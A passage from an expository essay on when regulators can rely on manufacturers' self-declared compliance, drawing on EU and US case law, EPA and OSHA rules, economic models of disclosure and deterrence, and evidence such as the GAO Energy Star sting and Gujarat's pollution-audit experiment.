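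The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), usually known as *Blaise*, upheld the regulation. The applicant supplies the studies because it has to prove that its product meets the requirements. It must provide the full text of each study, name who carried it out, and add peer-reviewed research on side effects from the previous ten years. The state that examines the application must then reach its own conclusion through an "independent, objective and transparent assessment". It can demand further studies, and it must withdraw or amend an authorisation that rests on false or misleading information. The court also held that authorities must not always give the applicant's studies more weight than other evidence.

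*Blaise* does not settle whether authorities do this in practice. The court looked only for a manifest error in the regulation, and it refused to judge the general rules by how the approval of glyphosate had gone. If an official copies the applicant's summary into the assessment report, that breaks the rules but does not make them invalid. Selection is also a problem, because an authority may never learn of a study that the applicant left out. Steptoe's *The Court of Justice of the EU rules that the pre-market approval*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that most of the evidence comes from studies that the applicant itself generated.

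Letting outsiders read the studies partly helps, because they may notice what the authority missed. Seven months before *Blaise*, a lower EU court ruled in favour of a man seeking two toxicity studies behind the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate, and of four members of the European Parliament seeking parts of the cancer studies, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*.

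An independent certifier does not always solve the problem either. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved the company's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the company's business records or the implants. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud.

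In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the EU law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also held that certifiers' role is to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a negligent certifier owes patients compensation. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Ms Schmitt's claim later that year. New EU rules on medical devices, also adopted in 2017, require surprise audits at least once every five years.

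*Schmitt* shows how the second conclusion can stop holding. A certifier may start with no reason to doubt a manufacturer and may not have to look for one, but it can't ignore a reason that turns up. The court did not say how strong the evidence had to be to trigger this duty. The duty also has the least effect when a certifier checks very little, because one that never opens the invoices is unlikely to find anything that would oblige it to do so.

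### Honest mistakes and false data in emissions rules

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leaves many technical choices about emissions testing to car manufacturers. For instance, a manufacturer may have to choose which of forty versions of a car to test on behalf of all of them, and the heaviest may produce a very different result from the lightest. A federal rule on cars, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), requires manufacturers to use "good engineering judgment" in all such decisions. If EPA asks in writing, the manufacturer has 15 working days to explain its reasoning, unless EPA allows longer. EPA can reject the decision if it does not reflect good engineering judgment.

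EPA's response depends on why the manufacturer got it wrong. If the manufacturer deliberately used incorrect information, deliberately overlooked something important, acted in bad faith or had no rational basis for the decision, EPA may suspend its certificate or declare it void from the start. If the decision was honest but another would have been better, the manufacturer has at least 30 days to respond, and EPA then applies its own ruling only to future decisions. The manufacturer can ask for a hearing in either case. The distinction is sensible because a company that risked losing its certificate over every debatable choice would have a strong reason to reveal as little as possible about how it made those choices.

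Another EPA rule, for off-road engines, allows the agency to revoke a certificate if the manufacturer submits false or incomplete information or inaccurate test data, or turns inspectors away. According to the text on FindLaw, revocation normally affects only engines the manufacturer still has, and applies to engines already sold to customers only if there was fraud or other serious misconduct. Revocation can therefore come too late to remove a bad product from use.

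EPA used its strongest power in 2010, when it voided the certificates for up to 200,000 off-road motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles. It had voided certificates for any kind of vehicle only once before. Four American companies had imported the vehicles for four large Chinese manufacturers, and a single consultant, MotorScience Enterprise, had compiled all the applications. According to the trade magazine ISHN's report of the announcement, *EPA voids certificates approving import of up to 200,000 small recreational vehicles* (2010), EPA believed that the consultant had intentionally submitted false or incomplete emissions data. This was EPA's allegation, not a court's finding. *Void Letter for Peace Industry Group (USA), Inc* is EPA's published notice to one of the four importers.

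EPA had issued these certificates in 2006 and 2007, so they stood for three or four years. EPA said it could not tell without proper tests whether the vehicles met the standards, and some may have met them. The case also shows that signatures from several companies may not be independent evidence. Each of the four companies had vouched for its own products, but one consultant had prepared all four sets of data. Consistency among the applications was therefore no evidence that any of them was right, though it might have reassured an official.

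### Why the workplace safety agency refused

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, rejected the same arrangement. It requires most electrical equipment at work to be approved by an independent laboratory, which tests the design before sale and then inspects each factory, typically two to four times a year. In 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations for low-risk equipment, as the EU does. OSHA invited evidence, received 74 comments and explained its refusal in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), published in the Federal Register.

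Several of those reasons concerned OSHA's own position. The law requires it to show, on substantial evidence, that a safety rule gives workers a high degree of protection, and commenters on both sides agreed that nobody had data comparing the safety of equipment with and without third-party approval. OSHA regulates employers, and it believed it had no power to recall, ban or seize a manufacturer's products. It estimated that a system of declarations would cost it about $360 million a year, when its whole budget was about $558 million and its programme for overseeing the laboratories cost about $1 million. The comparison leaves out what manufacturers pay the laboratories, so it measures the cost to OSHA and not the total cost of either system.

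OSHA's main objection to declarations themselves was that the authorities find faults only after the product is on sale. European inspectors had tested 226 portable lamps and found that 162 failed at least one technical requirement, 74 of them seriously. Of 210 extension-cord sets, about 58 per cent were unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or a recall. Supporters of declarations replied that the inspectors had picked these products partly because they were known to be bad, and they were right that the results are weak evidence about electrical goods in general. OSHA answered that unsafe products had still reached the shops, which is true but also happens under certification. The Commission cited a steam iron that killed someone after its manufacturer changed the design that a third party had tested.

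OSHA lacked a fair comparison between the two systems. Its closest evidence was injury figures for 2005, which showed 0.87 injuries per 100,000 workers from faulty electrical equipment in the EU and 0.46 from electrical machines, tools and appliances in the United States. OSHA admitted that the figures were collected differently and might not measure the same thing. Neither set counted injuries from equipment that broke the rules.

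The agency also worried that nobody checks whether a manufacturer is competent to test its own products or keeps its financial interest from affecting the result. Underwriters Laboratories, one of the approved laboratories, reported that 45 per cent of lighting products and 16 per cent of information technology equipment failed when it first tested them. Because it sells testing, it had an interest in reporting high failure rates. The Commission raised a stronger objection, which was that manufacturers also test prototypes and fix what fails, so a failure in the laboratory does not mean that a faulty product would have reached the shops. But the Commission had no data showing that manufacturers would catch as many faults on their own.

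OSHA concluded that accepting declarations "would increase the risk" of unsafe products in the workplace. Its evidence was not strong enough to show that, but it did support the weaker conclusion that nobody had shown declarations to be safe enough, which was all the law required for a refusal.

OSHA avoided calling the European system deficient, and it explained why manufacturers' declarations might suit cars and protective gear better than electrical goods. A few large, well-known companies dominate the car industry, recalls are expensive for them, and the government can ask a court to stop the sale of defective cars. Electrical goods come from many manufacturers, some of them small, foreign and hard to trace. A user or inspector can usually see whether protective gear complies, but not whether the wiring inside a machine does.

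### The conditions

No court or agency has laid down a single list of conditions for accepting a manufacturer's word, but the same ones keep recurring in these rules and disputes:

- The claim is precise enough to be false, which the word "safe" in the drone's manual is not.
- A named person signs it on behalf of a company that the regulator can reach. European inspectors often struggle to find out who made a faulty product.
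- The manufacturer and the regulator agree on the test method beforehand, so that the company can't choose a method after seeing the results.
- The regulator can inspect the technical file, and the company has a deadline for producing it.
- The company must report design changes and failures, because a true statement about last year's drone may be false of this year's.
- False statements carry penalties, and dishonesty costs more than an honest mistake. The penalty matters little if nobody is likely to catch the company.
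- A wrong statement would do little harm, or harm that someone can put right.
- An authority actually checks products on the market, with the staff, money and legal powers to act on what it finds.

The last two conditions probably matter most, because a precise claim, a signature and an open file help only if someone eventually checks them while the damage can still be repaired. Strength in one condition can also partly make up for weakness in another. A regulator needs little paperwork for a toy-sized drone flown over an empty field, but a great deal for an implant that thousands of patients will receive before anyone knows how it ages.

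### When a condition is missing

If the evidence covers only part of a claim, the regulator can limit the permit to that part. The drone company made all its test flights with no load, so the permit could forbid carrying a load until the company has tested the drone with one. This restricts the operator, but it gives the company a reason to do the missing tests.

A safety margin works best when the regulator knows roughly how wrong the figure could be. The drone's manual leaves open whether 12 metres a second is an average or a peak, so the regulator can assume the worse case, that 12 is the strongest gust the drone can handle. If gusts in that area reach one and a half times the average wind, the permit should limit flights to an average wind of 8 metres a second, because gusts would then reach 12. The regulator can't calculate a margin like this for a made-up figure, because nobody knows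 how far it is from the truth.

The regulator can also make its acceptance provisional. It might let the drone fly over a river for three months and require the operator to report every flight and failure. *State Farm* leaves room for this, since White noted that NHTSA could have suspended its requirement while it studied an airbag rule, even though it could not simply scrap the requirement. A provisional permit needs an end date and a list of the evidence that would make it permanent, or it will become permanent because nobody reviews it. It also makes sense only if early failures do little damage and are noticed quickly. The regulator can learn from a drone that falls into a river, whereas a fault in an implant may not show until years after the operation.

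If the possible harm is grave and the regulator can neither see the evidence nor withdraw the product later, it should usually refuse to accept the manufacturer's statement. But refusing has risks too. If the owner of a church can't use a drone to inspect the roof, they may send someone up a ladder instead, and on a windy day that could easily be more dangerous than using a drone whose manual makes doubtful claims.

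## When does a manufacturer have reason to tell the truth?

Regulators can't test every claim they accept, so they depend on manufacturers having something to lose by making false ones. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, using simple models in which one party knows a fact and another must act on the first party's report. Depending on the model, the second party should believe almost nothing or can work out almost everything. The results differ mainly because the models differ in whether the informed party can lie and what it would lose by lying.

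### When nobody can check

The regulator is worst off when the company can say anything, nobody can check it and no penalty follows. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such talk can still carry information, but only coarsely. In effect, the informed party reveals a range that contains the truth but not the exact figure.

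Suppose the inspection drone's true wind limit could be anything from 0 to 20 metres a second, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants the permit to match the true limit. The company wants it set 2 metres a second higher, which would bring in more work, but no higher than that, because crashes are bad for business. The regulator can't take an exact figure from the company at face value, because a company whose drone could manage 10 would then claim 12.

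But the regulator can believe a company that reports only whether its drone's limit is "below 6" or "above 6", if it responds with a permit for 3 or 13 respectively, the middle of each range. A company whose drone can manage only 4 would like a permit for 6. Since 3 is closer to 6 than 13 is, the company truthfully reports "below 6". The dividing line has to be at 6 because a company whose drone has a true limit of exactly 6 would like a permit for 8, which is equally far from 3 and 13.

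A manufacturer has reason to tell the truth mainly when it and the regulator want similar things. Crawford and Sobel found that, in the most informative equilibrium, the party receiving the message does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. If the drone company wanted only half a metre a second more than the regulator, it could credibly distinguish four ranges. If it wanted 5 metres a second more, or simply the highest permit it could get, the regulator should ignore its claims. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, but the theorem stands.

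### When silence is bad news

The regulator is much better off if the company can keep quiet but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many each box contains, and buyers can count them after the sale. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because one with seven would have promised seven and charged more. A seller who promises nothing must have an empty box. Knowing that buyers will reason this way, every seller reveals the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, a case Grossman chose because such a seller has the most reason to mislead.

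Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called games of persuasion, in which a salesman or a regulated firm selects data to show to a buyer or a regulator. The buyer or regulator does best to assume that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable. If the drone company reports how its drone flew in steady wind but not in gusts, the regulator should assume that gusts are a problem and write the permit accordingly.

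This requires a ban on lying, a company that knows the answer, and a regulator that can tell when something is missing. Milgrom mentioned but did not analyse the case where nobody can verify how many results exist, which is common with product tests. A drone that drifts out of position on half its flights will still produce about ten clean logs in twenty flights. A regulator that receives only those logs will be misled if it thinks the company made only ten flights. If the company had to announce each test flight in advance, the regulator would see that the other logs were missing.

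Milgrom analysed a reader who has time for only a few results. The firm shows its best ones, and a sensible reader assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This inference protects an official who knows how the firm chose the results, but not one who takes them as typical.

The regulator must also be able to act when a manufacturer withholds information. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty can refuse to pay for it, but a regulator that must accept every properly completed form has no similar option. American light-sport aircraft manufacturers, for example, lost little by keeping sparse records before the FAA began visiting them.

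When a fact is too expensive to prove, Grossman suggested that the company offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a breakdown. A promise to pay $10,000 if a drone fails costs the company an average of $100 per drone if one in a hundred fails, but $2,000 if one in five does. Refusing to offer the warranty therefore suggests that the company expects failures. Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common, and noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold him his burglar alarm. A warranty for the buyer also doesn't cover a passer-by hit by the drone.

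Grossman's results led him to doubt the value of broad disclosure laws. If disclosure is free, sellers will disclose anyway, and if they must reveal every material fact, they may overwhelm readers with irrelevant facts to protect themselves from lawsuits. But he urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion, because the result fails when disclosure is costly, as it is for most serious safety tests.

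### Which claims to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when it is worth paying to check a report. In his model, one person, such as a business owner who has borrowed money, has an uncertain income that nobody else can observe without an expensive audit. If the parties agree in advance which reports will lead to an audit, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender audits him only if he reports that he can't pay.

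The lender audits reports of bad results because a dishonest borrower could save money by making them. The payment must be the same for every report the lender doesn't audit, since the borrower would otherwise choose the unaudited report with the lowest payment.

A manufacturer making claims about its product has the opposite incentive, because it gains by reporting good results. Townsend's logic would suggest one default wind limit, say 6 metres a second, for every drone whose maker offers no evidence, and a test at the maker's expense for any company that wants a higher limit. No company could then gain by exaggerating on paper. The default still has to be low enough to be safe for nearly every drone on the market, because a company whose drone is unsafe even at 6 metres a second would accept that limit.

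The model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth and that the parties can commit to the rules. Townsend also found that random audits could do better than a fixed rule about which reports to check, and called this a major criticism of the fixed rule. Random audits may miss a dishonest company, so the penalty for those caught becomes important.

### How large must the penalty be?

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later theoretical paper, divides most work on direct communication into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. A signed declaration usually falls between the two, because the company can lie in it but may be penalized for it.

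Let G be what a manufacturer would gain by overstating what its product can do, p the chance that someone catches it, and F everything it would then lose, including fines, recall costs and lost sales. If it overstates, it gains G for certain and loses F with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pF. If it tells the truth, it gains nothing extra. A company that cares only about its average profit therefore has no reason to lie if

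pF ≥ G.

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) starts by comparing the benefit of a harmful act with the expected penalty. If overstating performance is worth $20 million to a manufacturer and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, a fine of at least $400 million is needed to deter it. If the manufacturer can pay only $100 million, a larger fine adds no deterrence, so the chance of detection must rise to at least 20 per cent.

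In the basic model, inspections cost money and fines cost society nothing, so the cheapest way to deter people is to set the highest fine they can pay and inspect less often. If a company has limited assets, the fine soon reaches the most it can pay, and the regulator can't cut inspections further without weakening deterrence.

Kaplow and Shavell also allow for inspectors who make mistakes. Suppose inspections miss 30 per cent of false claims and wrongly condemn 10 per cent of true ones. Both errors weaken deterrence, the second because a company that may be punished anyway has less to gain from honesty. Deterrence falls to 1 − 0.3 − 0.1, or 60 per cent of its original strength. To deter the company with $100 million, the chance of inspection would then have to rise from one in five to one in three.

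### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a harm is larger than the assets of whoever caused it. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because the company can't lose more than $100 million.

A company with limited assets also has less incentive to test. Suppose a $3 million test programme would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The programme would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But a company that can lose only $100 million would reduce its own expected losses by just $500,000, so it has a financial reason to skip the tests.

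In Shavell's model, liability works better if a company that took proper care owes nothing. Suppose the same programme cost $800,000. A company liable for every accident would still skip it, because running it would cut the expected penalty by only $500,000. If the company were instead liable only when it had skipped the programme, it would run it, because that would remove the whole expected penalty of $1 million (1 per cent of $100 million). This gives regulators a reason to specify which tests a careful manufacturer must run.

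Shavell considered several other remedies, and each has a drawback. Compulsory liability insurance makes the company pay for the expected harm through its premiums, but if the insurer can't see how careful the company is, insurance may make it less careful. Requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out companies that could pay for the average harm but not the worst case. Safety rules work directly, but only as well as the regulator can write them. The threat of prison may deter managers who have little money to lose, but imprisonment is costly to society. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) came to similar conclusions about the two remedies in its title.

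*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes injurers who escape detection from those who can't pay, two problems that earlier writers often treated as one. A higher fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but it has no effect on a company that would already lose everything under the lower one.

### Reasons to own up

A manufacturer may discover after the sale that its declaration was wrong. Kaplow and Shavell showed that an authority can get people to report their own violations by fining them no more than the penalty they would expect if they kept quiet. With a 5 per cent chance of detection and a $400 million penalty, the expected penalty is $20 million. If the authority sets the fine at exactly this amount, the violation is no more attractive than before, and the authority doesn't have to pay to investigate those who report themselves.

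A recall can easily change this calculation. If reporting means a $50 million recall, a company facing an expected penalty of $20 million saves money by staying silent. The chance of detection would have to rise to 12.5 per cent before the company had a financial reason to report.

Kaplow and Shavell observed that authorities often reduce penalties only modestly for people who confess, even when the chance of catching those who don't is well below one. They suggested that people may not report truthfully because the reduction is too small, because they underestimate the penalty, or because they know that detection is unlikely in their case. They also suggested that people may not realise they have something to report, as when a company doesn't know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

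### How much a declaration should change a regulator's mind

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 products are sound and 100 are not. Makers of sound products always sign a declaration, and makers of unsound ones sign with probability q. The chance that a product with a declaration is sound is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1q).

If every unsound maker signs, q is 1 and the answer is 90 per cent, which is what the regulator believed before it saw the form. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral because it is equally likely whatever the quality. If penalties stop four-fifths of the unsound makers from signing, q is 0.2 and the answer rises to about 98 per cent (900 out of 920). Officials could get the same result by catching four-fifths of the false declarations, but here the unsound makers choose not to sign.

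Suppose every maker signs again, but an independent laboratory also tests each product. The test passes 95 per cent of sound products and 10 per cent of unsound ones, so 855 sound and 10 unsound products pass. A pass raises the regulator's confidence that a product is sound to about 99 per cent. But 45 of the 135 products that fail are also sound, so the regulator might want a second test before banning any of them.

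A sound product is 9.5 times as likely as an unsound one to pass this test. For a manufacturer's declaration alone to be as informative, about nine in ten manufacturers of unsound products would have to refuse to sign one.

The results depend on the assumptions. If manufacturers learn to design for the test and 60 of the 100 unsound products pass, a pass raises confidence that a product is sound to only about 93 per cent. For a new kind of product, of which perhaps only half are sound, a pass on the original test raises that confidence from 50 to about 90 per cent. When a technology is new, regulators have the least experience of its makers and often know least about how many products are sound.

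### Lies and honest mistakes

A penalty for lying can deter a manufacturer from making claims it knows are false, but it gives a manufacturer that believes its own false claim no reason to act differently. In Grossman's example, the seller knows how many apples are in the box, but a drone company may be wrong about its own drone.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 unsound makers know their products are unsound and the other 60 sincerely believe theirs are fine. A penalty high enough to stop all 40 liars still leaves 60 false declarations, so only about 94 per cent of declared products are sound. Doubling the penalty would not raise that share. The independent test would, because it detects unsound products whether or not their makers know about the fault. Only about 6 of the 60 would pass, which brings the share of declared products that are sound to just over 99 per cent.

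Rare failures are especially hard for manufacturers to find. If a drone fails once in 10,000 flights, a company that flies it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If it then sells 1,000 drones and each makes 100 flights, it should expect about ten failures. The company could honestly declare that it knew of no problem, and its customers would find one within months. Fines for lying can't prevent this kind of honest mistake, but a duty to collect and report failures after sale can at least reveal it sooner.

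Wishful analysis is harder to classify. Suppose a drone drifts too far on three of twenty test flights, and the engineers discard two of the three because they suspect a faulty wind gauge. The failure rate falls from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent (1 in 18). They may be right about the gauge, but they would probably have been slower to suspect it if the drone had flown well. Nobody has lied, and an investigator would struggle to prove bad faith. A rule that sets, before testing begins, the grounds for discarding a flight would help more here than a larger fine.

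A law that punishes only deliberate falsehood can even make ignorance profitable. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its product is unsound, and that discovering a problem would cost it $20 million in sales. Testing then has an expected cost of $2 million, plus the cost of the test. If the company doesn't test, it can sign its claim sincerely and keep the sales. Penalties for carelessness, requirements to run specified tests, and rules like EPA's against deliberately overlooking something important all reduce this temptation.

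### Reputation

A manufacturer can damage its reputation through honest mistakes as well as lies, because customers who get a bad product may not care why it was bad. Klein and Leffler (1981) gave the standard economic account in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. According to Rasmusen's (1989) summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high to earn future profits, because they expect prices to stay above the cost of making one more unit.

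For example, suppose a company's reputation brings in an extra $5 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is worth $50 million today. If an overstatement gains the company $20 million and exposure would destroy its reputation immediately, a 40 per cent chance of exposure is enough to keep it honest. But if exposure is certain but takes ten years, the profits it would lose are worth about $19 million today, so overstating pays. Reputation gives a company even less reason to tell the truth if it plans to leave the market or is close to bankruptcy.

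Customers also have to notice failures and trace them to the manufacturer. This is easy when a drone won't take off. But if a drone falls in a gust, its owner may blame the pilot. Even an expert may be unable to tell whether the wind was above the limit in the manual if nobody recorded its speed.

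## What do declarations save, and how often are they wrong?

Whether a regulator should accept declarations depends partly on how much they save compared with certification and how often they are wrong. Economists have estimated the savings only indirectly, from trade figures. Testing companies and public authorities have measured error rates by checking products on the market, but their results depend heavily on how they chose the products and what they counted as a failure.

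### Trade after Europe switched to declarations

There is little data on what manufacturers spend on proving compliance, so *Technical Barriers to Trade* (Fliess, Gonzales and Schonfeld, 2008), a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examines trade instead. If declarations make it cheaper to sell in a country, that country should import more. The study covers three groups of products for which the EU introduced declarations: machinery in 1993, simple medical devices in 1995, and radio and telecoms equipment in 2000. Telecoms is the clearest case because the 2000 change did little except remove mandatory third-party assessment, while for the other two groups the EU introduced common technical standards at the same time as declarations.

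They used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In simplified form,

log(imports) = a + b₁ log(importer's GDP) + b₂ log(exporter's GDP) − b₃ log(distance) + dD,

where D is 1 if the importing country accepts declarations for the product that year and 0 if it doesn't. If d comes out at 0.23, for example, imports are about 26 per cent higher with declarations than without them (e^0.23 ≈ 1.26). The full model also allows for shared borders and languages, trade agreements and the euro. Many pairs of countries did not trade a given product at all, so the researchers first estimated the chance that a pair would trade it, and then how much.

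To separate the effect of declarations from other changes, the study included some products that remained outside the declaration system, as well as imports into Australia, Japan and the United States, which did not switch when the EU did. The table shows the estimated effect of declarations on imports between countries that already traded the product.

| Product group | From other EU countries | From OECD countries outside the EU | From 12 countries outside the OECD |
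|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and telecoms equipment | +11% | no clear change | +26% |
| Simple medical devices | +35% | +20% | +79% |
| Machinery, with comparison countries | −62% | −32% | +43% |
| Machinery, without comparison countries | no clear change | +66% | +217% |

The 12 countries outside the OECD, which included China, India and Brazil, gained most in every group. Fliess and colleagues suggest that manufacturers in these countries had found certification hardest, because they had few good laboratories at home and often had to use a certifier in the country where they wanted to sell. Delay was also expensive for all manufacturers, because a product may sell for only a year or two. In a survey from 1989–90, telecoms companies reported that approval took more than 130 days on average in several EU countries.

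The machinery estimates are not reliable. The estimated effect on imports from rich countries outside the EU is either a 32 per cent fall or a 66 per cent rise, depending on whether the model includes the three comparison countries. Trade in machinery within the EU also fell around 1993 for reasons the researchers could not identify, and they had only one type of machine outside the declaration system to compare with the rest.

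The medical device results are also a problem. Neither Germany nor Britain had required third-party approval for these products before 1995, so the switch to declarations should have made little difference in either country. In a separate analysis by country, British imports rose by 6 per cent, but German imports rose by 25 per cent. The estimated effect of declarations may therefore include some of the effect of the common European standards, or of something else that happened at the time. The researchers were confident that the effect was positive outside machinery, but treated its size as only indicative.

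Trade can also grow without any saving to society. A manufacturer that signs a declaration without testing anything can undercut honest competitors and export more. Fliess and colleagues mention this possibility and say they found no official records suggesting it was common in these industries, but trade figures can't rule it out. Honest manufacturers may save less than the certifier's fee, because many still pay for outside tests. Some do so because large customers insist on them, some because they want evidence in case someone sues, and some because they are too small to own the equipment.

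### Faults in European shops

In 2022 the TIC Council, the trade association for companies that test, inspect and certify products, took 120 electrical consumer goods at random from shop shelves in seven EU countries. All had the CE mark and none showed any sign of third-party assessment, so they were on sale on the basis of a declaration. A laboratory with no ties to the association tested them against the safety clauses of the European standards, such as those on overheating and double insulation. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), 85 of the 120 (71 per cent) failed. Of these, 28 (23 per cent of the sample) had faults that could hospitalise or permanently injure someone, damage property or start a fire.

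The association's members would earn more if the EU required third-party tests, and Nemko, which mentions no outside funding for the study, also sells such tests. Using an independent laboratory makes it less likely that anyone distorted the measurements, but the association still decided what to study and how to present it. The headline figure of 71 per cent also includes 57 products whose faults the testers did not consider dangerous, and a product could fail solely because of problems with its warnings.

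For a random sample of 120, a result of 23 per cent means that the true share of dangerous products was probably between 16 and 31 per cent. But choosing products at random from shop shelves leaves out goods ordered online, and it counts a lamp that sells ten units the same as one that sells a million. Sales volume matters because one bad declaration can cover a huge number of products. In 2007 one supplier withdrew several million toys in Europe and the United States because of lead in the paint, and Fliess and colleagues note that the toys had been sold under declarations in the main markets.

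Nemko also gives no failure rate for certified goods chosen and tested the same way, so we cannot tell how many of the 28 dangerous products a certifier would have stopped. OSHA had the same problem in 2010.

Public authorities have less reason than the testing industry to want a high failure rate, but their figures are harder to interpret. In a joint project published in June 2026, authorities from 13 European countries checked 173 electrical and electronic products and found 91 (53 per cent) non-compliant (Verma, 2026, *Why Products Still Fail RoHS, REACH, and POPs Compliance*). Laboratories tested for restricted chemicals such as lead, cadmium and certain plasticisers, but the 91 also include products with a missing CE mark or no reliable way to trace them to a manufacturer. Readers therefore can't tell from the total how many products exceeded a chemical limit. The limits also apply to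 each separate material in a product, so one solder joint with too much lead is enough to fail a whole device.

Inspectors also tend to look where they expect trouble, as they did with some of the lamps and extension cords that OSHA cited. Suppose that 10 in every 100 products on the market are faulty, and that inspectors are ten times as likely to pick a faulty product as a sound one. They will then pick 100 faulty products (10 × 10) for every 90 sound ones (90 × 1), a failure rate of 53 per cent. If the 13 authorities chose products this way, their result is consistent with a market in which nine products in ten comply.

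Counts of dangerous products are even less informative about how often declarations are wrong. The 2025 report of Safety Gate, the EU's alert system, lists 4,671 alerts, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many products the authorities checked.

Verma, who used to run environmental compliance programmes, describes how a declaration can be true when a company signs it and false a year later. A supplier may change the plating on a connector or the plastic in a cable without changing the part number. The part still works, so the engineers notice nothing, but it may now contain a restricted substance. A duty to review the declaration after a design change doesn't help if the manufacturer never hears about the change, but testing a few parts after a change of supplier might.

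The 23 per cent figure is probably the most useful of these, because it counts only dangerous faults and the testers did not choose products they already suspected. If it is roughly right, a large minority of the companies selling these goods either did not run the basic safety tests or ignored the results.

### Twenty invented products

Another way to test a system of declarations is to submit false ones. The Energy Star label is meant to show American shoppers that a product uses less energy than ordinary models. EPA and the Department of Energy ran the programme, and by 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models. Federal agencies had to buy labelled products in many categories, and some buyers could claim tax credits or rebates, so manufacturers had good reason to want the label.

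*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff invented four companies, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone, and sought the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, rejected two, and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

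The investigators began with ordinary products and then tried stranger ones. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because an automated system checked the energy figures and nobody read the description. It also approved an air cleaner whose picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. When the investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20 per cent more efficient than the best one on the official list, the programme asked them to confirm the figure. They confirmed it by email without providing any evidence, and the programme approved the product.

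Only four of the 20 products needed any independent verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the institute that had supposedly tested it told them it had not. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked a certificate from a designated laboratory. But they accepted the company's own assurance that the air cleaner met an outside laboratory's safety standard, without asking the laboratory. The fourth product, a string of lights with test results from an invented laboratory, was one of the three that got no answer.

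The result shows how easily a false claim could get through, but not how many real manufacturers made one. EPA and the Department of Energy replied that they also relied on tests of products already on sale and on complaints from competitors, neither of which GAO examined. According to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*, an EPA official added that approving fake products did consumers no harm because the products did not exist. That is true, but real firms contacted two of the fake companies wanting to buy from them, and a dishonest company with real products could have got the label just as easily.

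Complaints from competitors sometimes work. They led the Department of Energy to question how LG tested some of its refrigerators, and the department later ordered LG to remove the label from some models, although LG disputed the testing method in court. The threat of punishment was weaker. Some application forms warned that false statements were a crime but cited the wrong part of the US legal code, and others had no warning.

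In December 2009, three months before GAO published its results, EPA had already planned for approved laboratories and trade organisations to start testing products in most categories before they received the label. Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* reported that the agencies were making the programme harder to cheat. By then the programme had been labelling computer monitors for about 18 years and still had no independent check on the manufacturers' figures for them.

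### Auditors whom the factory pays

Requiring an independent check is a remedy only if the checker has no reason to mislead. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. At most of these factories, a private firm visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimney and the drain, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor is a third party in ISO/IEC's sense, but the factory chooses and pays it.

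The system had several safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licence for a false report. Yet factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

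*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the board, that tested whether better incentives would make auditors more honest. The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles, and randomly assigned about half to a new system.

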